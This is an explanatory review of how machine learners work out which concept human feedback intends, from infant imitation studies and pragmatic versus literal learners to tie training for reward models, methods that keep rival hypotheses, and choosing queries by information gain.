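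The researchers called this rational imitation. On their account, an adult who could have used her hands must have had a reason for using her head, whereas an adult with full hands had no alternative. Likewise, in the formula for showing, a demonstration conveys nothing if it was the only one available.

The original effect has reappeared in later studies, but its explanation has changed. Király, Csibra and Gergely, in *Beyond rational imitation*, found the effect when the adult made eye contact with the infants and called them by name: 64.7% copied the head action when her hands were free and 23.5% when they were not. When she did the same without addressing the infants, the figures were 29.4% and 44.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Király and colleagues also criticise the original account as impossible to refute because it treated both copying and not copying as rational.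 They now propose that being addressed leads infants to expect something worth learning and then to look for whatever the adult's circumstances do not explain.

How the infants copied the adult supports the idea that infants extract an aspect of an action. Of the 28 who imitated her, only three touched the lamp with their foreheads as she had done. Others used their mouths, noses or cheeks, as if they had learned to touch it with some part of the head rather than to repeat her exact movement.

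In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) offer a simpler explanation. An adult wrapped in a blanket looks strange, they argue, and this distracts infants from what she does with her head. They first reproduced the effect: 71.4% of infants copied her when her hands were free, and 28.6% when they were occupied. Then they let infants get used to the blanket by having her wear it throughout a five-minute warm-up. Her hands were still occupied when she lit the lamp, but 73.3% of the infants now copied her. If infants were reasoning about her lack of choice, the rate should have stayed low.

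Markus Paulus and colleagues offer a third explanation, that infants copy an action more readily when the adult's posture matches the one the infants would need, with hands on the table for support. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argue that other explanations also fit those results. The warm-up result also counts against the posture account, because the adult's hands were holding the blanket.

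One replication attempt found no effect. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 63 children and found that 46.2% copied the head action when the adult's hands were visible and 45.9% when they were covered. Their experimenter did not shiver or say she was cold, so the children may not have understood why she was holding the blanket. Even so, with three competing explanations and a failed replication, these studies only weakly support building pragmatic inference into a machine on the grounds that infants do it.

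### When the person was not teaching

A learner that assumes it is being taught will misread someone who is just doing the task. Suppose a robot knows that it may use a pavement but not whether it may cross the grass beside it. The two routes are equally good, and a person takes the pavement. A literal learner that began with even odds would put the probability that the grass is off limits at two thirds. A pragmatic learner might be certain that it is, because a teacher would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed. But a person who was willing to use the grass, and wasn't trying to teach, would take the pavement half the time.

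Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use this example to argue that the literal assumption is safer. They also prove a general ranking. In any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. a pragmatic learner with a person who is teaching
2. a literal learner with a person who is teaching
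3. a literal learner with a person who is only doing the task
4. a pragmatic learner with a person who is only doing the task

The proof compares each combination with the next. The first is at least as good as the second because the pragmatic learner is, by definition, the best response to a teacher. The second is at least as good as the third because, with a literal learner, a teacher by definition does at least as well as someone who isn't teaching. The third is at least as good as the fourth because the literal learner is the best response to a person who is only doing the task.

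In the coffee example, a learner that guesses the more probable reward would be right 77%, 71%, 68% and 67% of the time in these four cases. The last figure is an average, and accuracy is much lower when the person is indifferent to the apple and not teaching. The pragmatic learner is then right only a third of the time, compared with two thirds for the literal learner.

Milli and Dragan conclude from the ranking that it is worse to be wrong about a person who isn't teaching than about one who is. But this compares the second combination with the fourth, which differ in the person as well as the learner, and a designer can choose only the learner. In the coffee example, switching from a literal to a pragmatic learner gains about six percentage points with a teacher and loses less than two with anyone else. The pragmatic learner would be the better choice if more than about a fifth of people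 were teaching. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it ranks the payoffs without giving the differences between them.

Milli and Dragan's experimental evidence is harder to rebut. They gave both kinds of learner the paths that people had produced in the coloured-tile experiment. The pragmatic learner did slightly worse than the literal one even with people asked to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic learner did better, as the theory predicts. It therefore failed to do better with real people because they depart from the model.

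Part of that difference arises because some people who are asked to teach don't do so in the way the model assumes. The model of doing better described 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, but the model of teaching better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The pragmatic learner was still ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

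An equal blend of the two models predicted the teachers' behaviour far better than either did alone, but a learner that used the blend was no better at inferring the reward. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with an example of nine demonstrations and two possible rewards. Six of the demonstrations each fit only one reward. The other three are identical and fit both, but one comes from a person with the first reward and two from people with the second. A model can predict the whole set well because it is right about the six clear cases, even if it treats the ambiguous demonstration as equally likely under either reward. Another model can be worse at predicting the clear cases but better for inferring rewards, because it correctly gives two-to-one odds in favour of the second reward when it sees the ambiguous demonstration.

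A learner could assume that someone is teaching only when there are signs of it, much as the infants in the study by Király and colleagues responded differently when the adult addressed them. This would protect against the mistake on the pavement, but it would not have helped with the coloured tiles, where the pragmatic learner gained nothing even though the people had been explicitly told to teach.

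Milli and Dragan prefer to keep the learner literal and make it easier to teach. The tile experiment supports this, since a standard algorithm learned more from people who were deliberately demonstrating, without guessing their intentions. If people can predict what a simple learner will conclude, they can choose examples that prevent its mistakes, such as two paths that differ only in their distance from the apple.

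All of this assumes that the teacher has noticed what the learner might get wrong. If an inattentive teacher carries the cup straight over the laptop, a pragmatic learner could take the mistake as a deliberate lesson that the laptop doesn't matter.

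## Examples that differ in one aspect

A contrast pair is two outcomes chosen to differ in one aspect and agree in the others, such as two paths that differ only in their distance from the apple. A teacher shows the robot that this distance matters by preferring one path, or that it doesn't matter by judging the two equally good. In the second case, the pair is a tie.

Developers of reward models use pairs of answers that differ in the intended aspect and pairs that differ only in an irrelevant one. For example, a preference between a correct and an incorrect version of the same answer teaches the model to be sensitive to correctness, while two equally good answers that differ only in length teach it to be indifferent to length.

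### Near misses and the method of difference

John Stuart Mill described the logic of such comparisons in *A System of Logic* (1843). His method of difference compares a case where something happens with a case where it doesn't. If the cases are otherwise alike in every respect but one, that respect is the cause or part of it. His method of agreement looks for the one circumstance that several cases share. Robots that keep whatever stays the same across demonstrations use the method of agreement, so an apple that never moves can mislead them. The method of difference avoids this problem if someone can produce two cases that differ in only one respect.

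Patrick Winston brought the idea into artificial intelligence with his MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. His program learned concepts partly from near misses, which are non-examples that differ from the program's current description in one feature. That feature is the only candidate for why a near miss failed, whereas a non-example that differs in five features could have failed because of any of them. In *Learning*, a recorded lecture, Winston (2010) illustrates the method with an arch of three blocks. If the two upright blocks touch and the teacher rejects the structure, the program adds the rule that they must not touch.

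Further positive examples have the opposite effect. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lesson, a program starts with a description of a table lamp with a flat base, but other lamps can have clamps or legs as bases. If the teacher accepts a lamp with a clamp, the program can generalise "flat base" to "any base". The accepted lamp works like a tie, because it shows that the difference doesn't matter.

Murdock (1997), in a summary of Winston's work, stresses that the teacher must choose the examples carefully. Whether an example is a near miss also depends on what the program has learned so far, so a teacher who doesn't know the program's current description can't be sure of producing one.

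### How a tie selects the weights

In the chatbot example, every pair sets a correct long answer against a wrong short one, and any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit the labels. Suppose the developer adds two correct answers, one long and one short, whose feature difference is (0, 1). The tie goes into the training data twice, once with the long answer as the winner and once with the short one. Its average loss is

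−½ [log σ(w₂) + log σ(−w₂)].

This loss is lowest at w₂ = 0, where the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The original pairs still require w₁ + w₂ = 2, so only the weights (2, 0) minimise both losses.

| Weights (correctness, length) | Loss on the original pairs | Loss on the tie |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| (1, 1) | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| (0, 2) | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| (3, −1) | 0.37 | 0.81 |

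One such tie is enough here, even among a million original pairs, because the original pairs fit every point on the line equally well. But the tie must be recorded with both labels, one win for each answer. If the developer recorded only a win for the long answer, the loss would keep falling as the length weight w₂ grew, so training would raise it without limit. With many ties, choosing one label for each by coin flip gives the same balance on average.

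Opposite labels do not simply cancel out, because a label moves the weights further when the model finds it surprising. At w₂ = 2, the model gives the long answer a probability of 0.88. A win for the long answer raises the weight by an amount proportional to 0.12, and a win for the short one lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.88, so the average push is 0.38 downwards. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues derive the general formula. If the model's rewards for the two answers differ by m, and the answers' spurious features differ by d, the average push against the spurious weight is

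½ tanh(m/2) × d.

When the model already gives both answers the same reward, m is zero. The two labels then push equally hard in opposite directions, so the tie has no effect on average.

When the ordinary labels themselves favour length, ties reduce the length weight but do not remove it. A tie has no difference in helpfulness, and random labels make its average length difference zero, so in the linear approximation for noisy labels, ties affect only b, the average squared length difference. If a share s of all pairs are ties, and t is their average squared length difference, b + ts/(1 − s) replaces b in the equations. The table shows the results with t = 1 for the earlier case in which helpfulness and length both had a weight of 0.13.

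| Share of ties | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 25% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.03 |

As the share of ties grows, the weights approach 0.20 and 0. When ties have larger length differences, fewer of them are needed because t is larger. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, the squared spurious differences were five times as large in ties as in ordinary pairs. At that ratio, their formula predicts that the spurious weight will fall to about a third if 30% of pairs are ties, and the measured reductions matched the formula.

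### Which ties to use

The same researchers added ties to the training data for the neural network that had been right only 25% of the time when the spurious correlation was reversed. With ties as a quarter of the data, its accuracy rose to about 70% once the training set reached 32,000 pairs. Ties made little visible difference with small training sets, where a shortage of data caused most of the errors.

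For the language model that chose between hotels, the ties were randomly labeled pairs of hotels of nearly equal quality. The table shows the model's accuracy with and without these ties.

| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties, small spurious differences | 91% | 82% | 77% |
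| With 30% ties, large spurious differences | 92% | 83% | 87% |

A model that ignored the spurious details should do about equally well in all three columns, so some reliance on them probably remained.

Some ties help more than others, and *Selective Tie Learning* proposes a way to choose them. The developer trains a model on ordinary pairs, then makes candidate ties by changing the spurious features of each winning answer. The trained model scores both answers in each candidate. The developer keeps the candidates with the largest differences in reward and trains a new model on the ordinary pairs plus these ties. Ties with larger differences change the new model more during training, and under certain statistical assumptions the change is also more likely to be useful.

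In a new version of the hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In the task where safe answers usually had more emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The advantage shrinks as more of the pool is selected, since the two methods then use more of the same ties.

With real answers, this rule could select the worst ties, those where a rewrite accidentally introduces an error. A good reward model would score the two versions very differently, so the developer would keep the pair, and training would then teach the model to ignore the error. The hotel experiment avoids this because changing the size of a lobby doesn't change the price of a room. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their method starts from an existing pool of ties and leaves open how to build a reliable one.

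A developer could also construct pairs in which the better answer is the shorter one. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the original tie experiments, compares this approach with ties. Such a pair lowers the length weight more than a tie does, but the developer can only construct it for an aspect they can name and measure. Too many of these pairs can also make the weight negative, so that the model favors shorter answers. Ties with balanced labels stop changing the weight when it reaches zero.

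*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes an intermediate method. It labels every tie against the favoured style and weights the ties so that they exactly cancel the average style difference in the ordinary pairs. This removes the average bias at the start of training, but not the influence that comes from style's correlations with factual accuracy. The cancellation can also fail when style varies with question format. Random labels avoid that problem but leave the bias in the ordinary pairs.

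### Changing one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines ties with pairs that differ in an intended aspect. The method, Crome, starts from a question and two labelled answers. A language model lists qualities that should determine which answer is better, such as factuality and relevance. It then makes the better answer worse in one of these qualities, or the worse answer better, while changing as little else as possible. Each rewrite and its original become a new labelled pair.

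The program makes ties by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so neither should be preferred, whatever its length or format. The program keeps only the artificial pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, then trains a new reward model on these and the original data. Nobody has to list the spurious aspects, because the ties contain whatever differences the answers have.

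Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriter. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. The table gives accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark for models that started from Gemma-2-9B and compared two answers directly.

| Method | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
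|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

The advantage was smaller for models that scored each answer separately. Among these, Crome scored 2.0 points higher than RRM overall but 3.3 points lower on hard chat.

Another benchmark, reWordBench, alters the text in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as by paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant code. Crome did better than the other methods on 21 of 23 such changes. Its accuracy was still 19.8% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench, compared with a drop of 21.5% for RRM, so most of the sensitivity to these changes remained.

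Every rewrite draws on what a strong language model has learned about good answers, which could account for part of the gain. With the weaker Gemma-3-27B as the rewriter, Crome scored 85.2%, still ahead of RRM at 82.5%. Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that the method contributes more than what the rewriter has learned. But a 27-billion-parameter model may still have learned a good deal that the 9-billion-parameter reward model has not.

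Every version of Crome that included ties did better than the version with only the one-quality rewrites. Ties from unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the worse answer until its content matched the better one. Ties from unrelated questions may have done less well there because the model learns indifference from them in an unusual situation, where neither answer is relevant. A linear reward would have to carry that indifference over to every question, but a neural network could learn to ignore length only in that situation.

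### Rewrites as probes

A rewrite can also reveal which existing labels a reward model is using badly. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) start with the preferred answer in each pair and change only its surface, using fixed rules that remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition, or replace confident phrases with neutral ones. A rewrite must usually share at least 55% of its tokens with the original. The threshold is 85% for mathematics and 75% for code, and rewrites of both must keep every number.

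During training, the current reward model scores the original answer and its rewrites against the rejected answer. If the model's preference changes a lot, the method gives that pair less weight. For example, suppose the preferred answer leads by 2.0 points originally and by 1.4 after the program removes the formatting. The change is 0.6, so the pair's weight falls from 1 to 0.4. The method adds a penalty if the preference reverses, but the weight never falls below 0.1.

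Liu and colleagues tested the method on RM-Bench, where surface cues are a poor guide to quality on the hard questions. With Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, accuracy on the hard questions rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, while accuracy on the easy ones stayed at about 91%. With the larger Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the hard questions rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. On another benchmark, RewardBench 2, the larger model gained only 0.1 points overall.

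Measuring sensitivity repeatedly during training gave an overall accuracy of 73.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training. Measuring it only once, before training, gave 66.4%. An untrained reward model has not yet learned any shortcut, so its sensitivity is a poor guide to which pairs will cause problems later. Repeated measurement increased training compute by about 12%.

Adding the rewrites as extra training pairs lowered accuracy to between 71.8% and 72.6%. Each extra pair compared a rewritten good answer with the rejected one, so it taught the model that the rewrite was better than a bad answer. The result isn't evidence against ties, which teach the model that the rewrite is as good as the original.

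DynaCF reweights existing pairs, so it can help only if some of them already separate the aspects.

### When a rewrite changes something else

If the two answers in a tie also differ slightly in correctness, the learned weights change only a little. Suppose padding an answer also introduces minor errors that lower its correctness by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The feature difference is then (−0.1, 1) instead of (0, 1), and the tie requires w₂ = 0.1w₁. Together with w₁ + w₂ = 2, this gives weights of about (1.82, 0.18). The length weight is no longer zero, but it is still far below the 1 it had without the tie. This agrees with what Moya and colleagues found, that pairs of nearly equal quality also work.

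A badly mistaken tie is worse. If hurried raters judge a correct short answer and a wrong long one equally good, the tie requires w₁ = w₂, because the feature difference is (1, −1). Training then settles on the weights (1, 1), which reward length as much as correctness.

A reader of the post on tie training asked how ties could help when judges mistake an answer that looks good for one that is good. The reply was that ties can help a model approach the best judgement available, but not exceed it. If careful reviewers judge two answers equal and a hurried reviewer would prefer the more polished one, training on the pair as a tie reduces the weight on polish. Any error the careful reviewers share with the hurried one stays in the reward.

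Asking those reviewers to pick the slightly better answer instead of marking a tie would give the model more information about quality. But according to the post, surface features are especially likely to sway a choice between nearly equal answers, and the labels would then strengthen the weights that the developer wanted to shrink.

Some aspects cannot change without changing others. An answer that covers more facts needs more words, unless the writer cuts something else. Deleting "probably" makes a sentence more confident, but it also changes the claim. In the robot example, staying further from the laptop may require a longer path or bring the cup closer to the person. The teacher can compare whole paths, but no two will differ only in their distance from the laptop.

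Srivastava and colleagues raise the same difficulty for text. Changing a text's clarity may also change its length, and a paraphrase meant to vary only the style may alter the content. They prefer their unrelated questions partly because these require no rewriting.

An aspect may also matter in one setting and not in another, as length does when someone has asked for a short answer. Mill noted that causes sometimes combine to produce effects that nobody could predict from each cause alone. When aspects interact like this and a teacher judges two examples equally good, the model is justified in ignoring the aspect that differs, but only in situations similar to the one the teacher judged.

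### How many contrasts are enough

For a linear reward with n spurious features, at least n ties are needed to force every spurious weight to zero. Each tie confines the weights to a boundary and so removes one dimension of freedom, whereas an ordinary preference only excludes the weights on one side of the boundary.

A tie does not have to isolate a single feature. A tie that changes both length and formatting requires w₂ + w₃ = 0, and another that changes only length requires w₂ = 0, so together they set both weights to zero. Ties that vary many features in different combinations can therefore shrink the weights on aspects nobody has named. If pairs of features interact, however, the number of weights grows much faster, because 100 features have 4,950 possible pairs.

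Srivastava and colleagues prove that, for rewrites that change one intended quality, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious aspects. With ten intended qualities, going from 100 spurious aspects to 10,000 would require only about twice as many examples.

But the theorem assumes perfect rewrites and a reward that depends on a few intended qualities. It also assumes that changing an intended quality never changes a spurious one, which rules out the link between clarity and length that the researchers describe. The result explains why a developer may not need to list every spurious aspect, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many examples real text would require.

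Companies may already have many suitable ties. The post on tie training reports the impression that some companies let annotators mark two answers as equally good, then leave those pairs out of training. Using these pairs would take little extra work, and their answers would differ in the ways real answers do.

Researchers can also search for a reward model's mistakes without naming any aspects in advance. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a language model trained to give good answers. At each step, it favours those of its most likely next words that the reward model scores poorly. The result should be a good answer with a low score. A second language model, trained on reversed preferences, produces bad answers with high scores in the same way. Pathmanathan and Huang extend the training data with corrected pairs for the 5% of original examples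 that the reward model fits best.

On average, the retrained models were more robust to padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings. These pairs can differ in many aspects, so training on them corrects a mistake without showing which aspect caused it. The pairs also depend on the first language model's answers being good, which the researchers checked with two other language models, not people.

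*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to do without contrasting examples. It splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts and computes the reward from only one. Training encourages that part to predict the labels with as little information as possible, and removes from the other part anything that predicts the labels. The paper reports less sensitivity to length and flattery. But if correct answers are always longer, the training data can't show whether to keep correctness or length.

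### Whether the bias moves elsewhere

Ties that vary only one spurious feature can cause bias substitution, much as a length penalty can. Suppose the correct answer in every original pair is also longer and better formatted, so the difference in correctness, length and formatting is (1, 1, 1). Gradient descent from zero gives each feature a weight of 0.67. Adding ties that differ only in length changes the weights to (1, 0, 1), which removes the length bias but raises the weight on formatting by half. If the ties also vary formatting, independently of length, the weights become (2, 0, 0).

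Variety therefore protects against substitution, but only for features that vary within the ties. A developer who asks a language model to change an answer "in lots of ways" gets the kinds of variation that model tends to produce. If the model never makes an answer more flattering, for example, the ties do nothing to discourage a preference for flattery.

The strongest available evidence on substitution comes from tests that used Crome to select the best of several answers, because selecting the highest-scoring answer favours whatever the reward model overvalues. With 32 candidates, GPT-4 rated Crome's selection above an ordinary reward model's in 44.8% of cases and below it in 21.9%, and rated the rest equal. However, GPT-4's ratings may favour certain styles. In a separate test with harmful requests, Crome selected fewer harmful answers without selecting noticeably more refusals of harmless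 requests.

Srivastava and colleagues did not report whether the chosen answers became more confident or flattering. The tie experiments reversed only correlations the researchers had built in, and Liu and colleagues used fixed benchmarks, so neither would have detected a new bias in a policy trained on the corrected reward.

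## Keeping rival interpretations and asking between them

A contrast pair can show which aspect matters, but only if someone thinks of the right contrast. A learner can help find it by keeping several interpretations of the same labels, identifying outcomes on which the interpretations disagree, and asking a person about those outcomes.

A learner with a single interpretation cannot do this. In the chatbot example, a model with the weights (0, 2), which reward only length, gives a correct short answer a 12% chance of beating a wrong long one. That prediction looks confident, and it doesn't reveal that the weights (2, 0), which fit the labels equally well, would give 88%. The weights (1, 1) give 50%, but a model also gives 50% when two answers really are equally good. The learner needs at least two sets of weights to tell a close call from an unresolved ambiguity.

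### Where the boundary lies and which concept was meant

Machine-learning researchers often tell a fable about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden in a forest. The network sorted the army's photographs perfectly but failed on new ones, because the photographers had taken all the pictures with tanks in one kind of weather and all the pictures without tanks in another. Versions differ on whether the tanks were photographed on sunny or cloudy days.

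Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in an online encyclopedia covering AI alignment, uses the tank fable to distinguish two problems. In active learning, a program chooses which examples a person should label, often ones near the edge of the concept it has already formed. Brightness is a simple concept, so the program would probably learn it first. It might then show the user random pixel patterns of medium brightness. The user, unaware of what is going on, truthfully answers that none of them is a tank. From these answers the program learns that only very bright pictures count, which brings it no closer to learning about tanks.

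A person looking at the same photographs would ask whether the labels meant tanks, sunny days or bright pictures. This is a concept question, because it is about which concept the labels refer to. A boundary question is about how far an assumed concept extends. In the chatbot example, "Is 400 words better than 300?" is a boundary question, while asking someone to compare a correct short answer with a wrong long one is a concept question.

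Arbital suggests some untested ways to find a second concept. One is to block the concept the program has learned and train again, to see whether anything else explains the labels. Another is to generate random examples of the learned concept and check whether a program can distinguish them from the real positive examples. If the learned concept were brightness, for example, random bright pictures would lack the tanks in the army's photographs.

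In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated the fable with real images. Their classifier perfectly separated tanks on bright days from forests on dark days, but made mistakes on new images in which brightness was a less reliable clue. An algorithm from their company, Aligned AI, then found a second hypothesis that also fitted the original labels. A person could tell which hypothesis was about tanks from the two images on which they disagreed most. The post includes example images but no accuracy figures, and a reader who asked how the algorithm worked was promised a paper.

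*Ambiguity Detection* proposes making a classifier more cautious by adding a penalty to the training loss for the share of all possible inputs that its classes cover. The classifier would then output "I don't know" for anything far from its examples. It might flag a tank under a cloudy sky as unfamiliar, but it would not identify the competing concepts, so the person would still have to work out what to clarify.

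### Training the rivals to differ

Models trained separately tend not to provide rival interpretations, because the same inductive bias leads them all to the same easy feature. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a method that trains several output heads on one neural network to differ. Each head makes its own predictions from shared internal features.

Suppose the labelled images show only cows on grass and camels on sand. The method also needs unlabelled images from the setting where the classifier will be used, including some cows on sand and camels on grass. Training minimises

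Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(fᵢ).

L(fᵢ) is the loss of head i on the labelled images, so every head must fit the labels. I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled images, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. D(fᵢ) is an optional penalty that discourages outcomes such as a head predicting "camel" for every unlabelled image. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two terms.

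Minimising the mutual information between heads' predictions favours heads that use different features. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work, because a head could use the same feature as another head and give the opposite answer on every unlabelled image. Suppose the four combinations of animal and background are equally common. A head that recognises animals and a head that recognises backgrounds agree on half the images, and their mutual information is zero because knowing one prediction does not help to predict the other. Two heads that always give opposite answers have a mutual information of one bit, the same as two identical heads.

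If the unlabelled images also showed only cows on grass and camels on sand, any two heads that fitted the labels would give the same answers on those images, so the method could not separate the animal from the background.

To choose between the heads, the program ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads' predictions differ. A person labels the top few (a single image, such as a cow on sand, can be enough), and the program keeps the head that gets most of them right.

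Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs in which every labelled waterbird appeared against water and every labelled landbird against land. DivDis classified 82.4% of photographs correctly on its worst combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for two separately trained models on theirs. Applying the same selection step to the separately trained models raised their accuracy only to 36.0%, so most of the gain came from training the heads to differ. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis also did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

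In another test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck. Maps of the image regions that influenced each head showed that one used the digit and the other the vehicle. A person who knew that the label was about vehicles could choose the right head from a single training image, without labelling anything new.

The method did less well on a dataset of celebrity faces, where its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%. JTT, a rival method, reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned it with group labels, but only 40.6% when they tuned it for average accuracy.

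A preference label is also binary, so the same loss could in principle train several reward models. The developer would need unlabelled pairs in which correctness and length do not always go together.

### A coin and one bit of feedback

The ACE agent applies a similar idea to CoinRun, where ordinary agents learn to go right instead of getting the coin. According to *CoinRun*, ACE first trained on the usual levels, with the coin at the far right. It then explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places, moving mostly right and saving the images from the first 50 time steps. It received no reward in these levels, but they included situations absent from the original ones, such as a coin far from the end wall.

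The algorithm compared these images with those from the original levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. It could then get one bit of information from a person by showing them a high-scoring image for each function and asking which was correct. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

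In 50,000 further levels, this agent got the coin 71.70% of the time, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. Unlike the ordinary agent, it also turned back for coins it had passed. Part of the improvement may have come from extra practice, since the ordinary agent had never trained on levels with the coin elsewhere.

A "prudent" version, which maximised the average of the two rewards without asking anyone, got the coin in 65.42% of levels. Serving both goals works well when one outcome can satisfy both, as when an agent collects the coin and then continues to the end, but it helps less when the goals conflict. In the chatbot example, the average of the rewards (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), which ranks a correct long answer highest but gives the same score to a correct short answer and a wrong long one.

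The lead author and some co-authors worked for Aligned AI, which developed ACE and calls the algorithm proprietary. The company was therefore reporting results for its own product, and the paper does not give enough detail for others to reproduce the step that finds the second reward.

### Choosing a question by information gain

Once a learner has several interpretations, it can calculate how much each possible question would help. The information gain of a query is the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about the reward once it has the answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write it as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty:

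information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, the entropy H is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first entropy measures how unsure the learner is about what the person will say. The second measures how unsure the person would be when answering, averaged over the possible weights. A good question therefore has an answer that the learner can't predict but the person can give easily.

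Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The table compares four questions it could ask. The middle columns give the probability that the person picks the first answer under each set of weights.

| Question | Feature difference | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | Information gain | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct long or wrong short? | (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.21 |
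| Correct short or wrong long? | (1, −1) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.32 bits | 0.50 |
| Correct long or correct short? | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.09 bits | 0.42 |
| The same answer twice | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The first question is the kind already in the training data. All three sets of weights predict the same answer, so the learner would learn nothing by asking it again. For the second question, the average probability is 0.50, so the first entropy is 1 bit. The entropy of the person's answer is 0.53 bits under (2, 0) and (0, 2) and 1 bit under (1, 1), which averages 0.68 bits. The difference is 0.32 bits, so one answer removes, on average, about a fifth of the learner's initial log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty. If the person picks the correct short answer, the probabilities of the three sets of weights become 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08.

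The last column shows volume removal, an older criterion that chooses the question expected to eliminate the largest share of the probability across possible rewards. It gives the question with two identical answers the highest possible score, because the learner cannot predict the reply. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this happens in general. In their less extreme example, a robot that knows nothing about a person's preferred speed asks whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better. A correct answer would halve the range, but the person can't tell the two speeds apart.

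*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two criteria in simulations and with real users, who each answered 15 questions chosen by each criterion. Information gain led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty, such as the time a question takes to answer, from each question's expected information gain. Their robot stops asking when the penalty exceeds the expected gain for every remaining question.

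### Labels, demonstrations and features

In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) distinguish three kinds of query. In a label query, the robot performs the task and asks whether it did it correctly. In a demonstration query, it sets up a new situation and asks the person to show it what to do. In a feature query, it asks directly about an aspect of the task.

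They first looked at what people ask. Twelve participants watched videos of simple tasks, such as sorting coloured objects into a bin, and asked about 41 questions each. In a second experiment, 18 people taught a robot three kitchen skills and answered the robot's questions, which the researchers had written.

| Kind of query | Example from the robot | Share of people's own questions | Time to ask | Time to answer |
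|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 14% | 14.1 s | 3.3 s |
| Demonstration | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 4% | 7.4 s | 24.1 s |
| Feature | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 82% | 9.6 s | 7.2 s |

Of the feature queries people asked, 28% were about whether a feature mattered at all, which makes them concept questions. Another 37% were about which values a feature could take, which makes them closer to boundary questions. The rest were about whether a feature had to have a particular value.

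Thirteen of the 18 teachers thought the robot's feature queries were the smartest. Ten thought label queries were the easiest to answer, though the differences in ease were not statistically significant. Each kind of query was paired with a different skill, so some of the differences may come from the skills rather than the queries.

Feature queries are also the hardest for a robot to generate, because it must refer to the feature in a way the person will understand. It can sometimes do this without words, for example by showing several ways of holding a bottle and asking whether the difference matters. Label queries don't require the robot to identify a feature, but the robot can't tell from a "no" which part of the movement was wrong.

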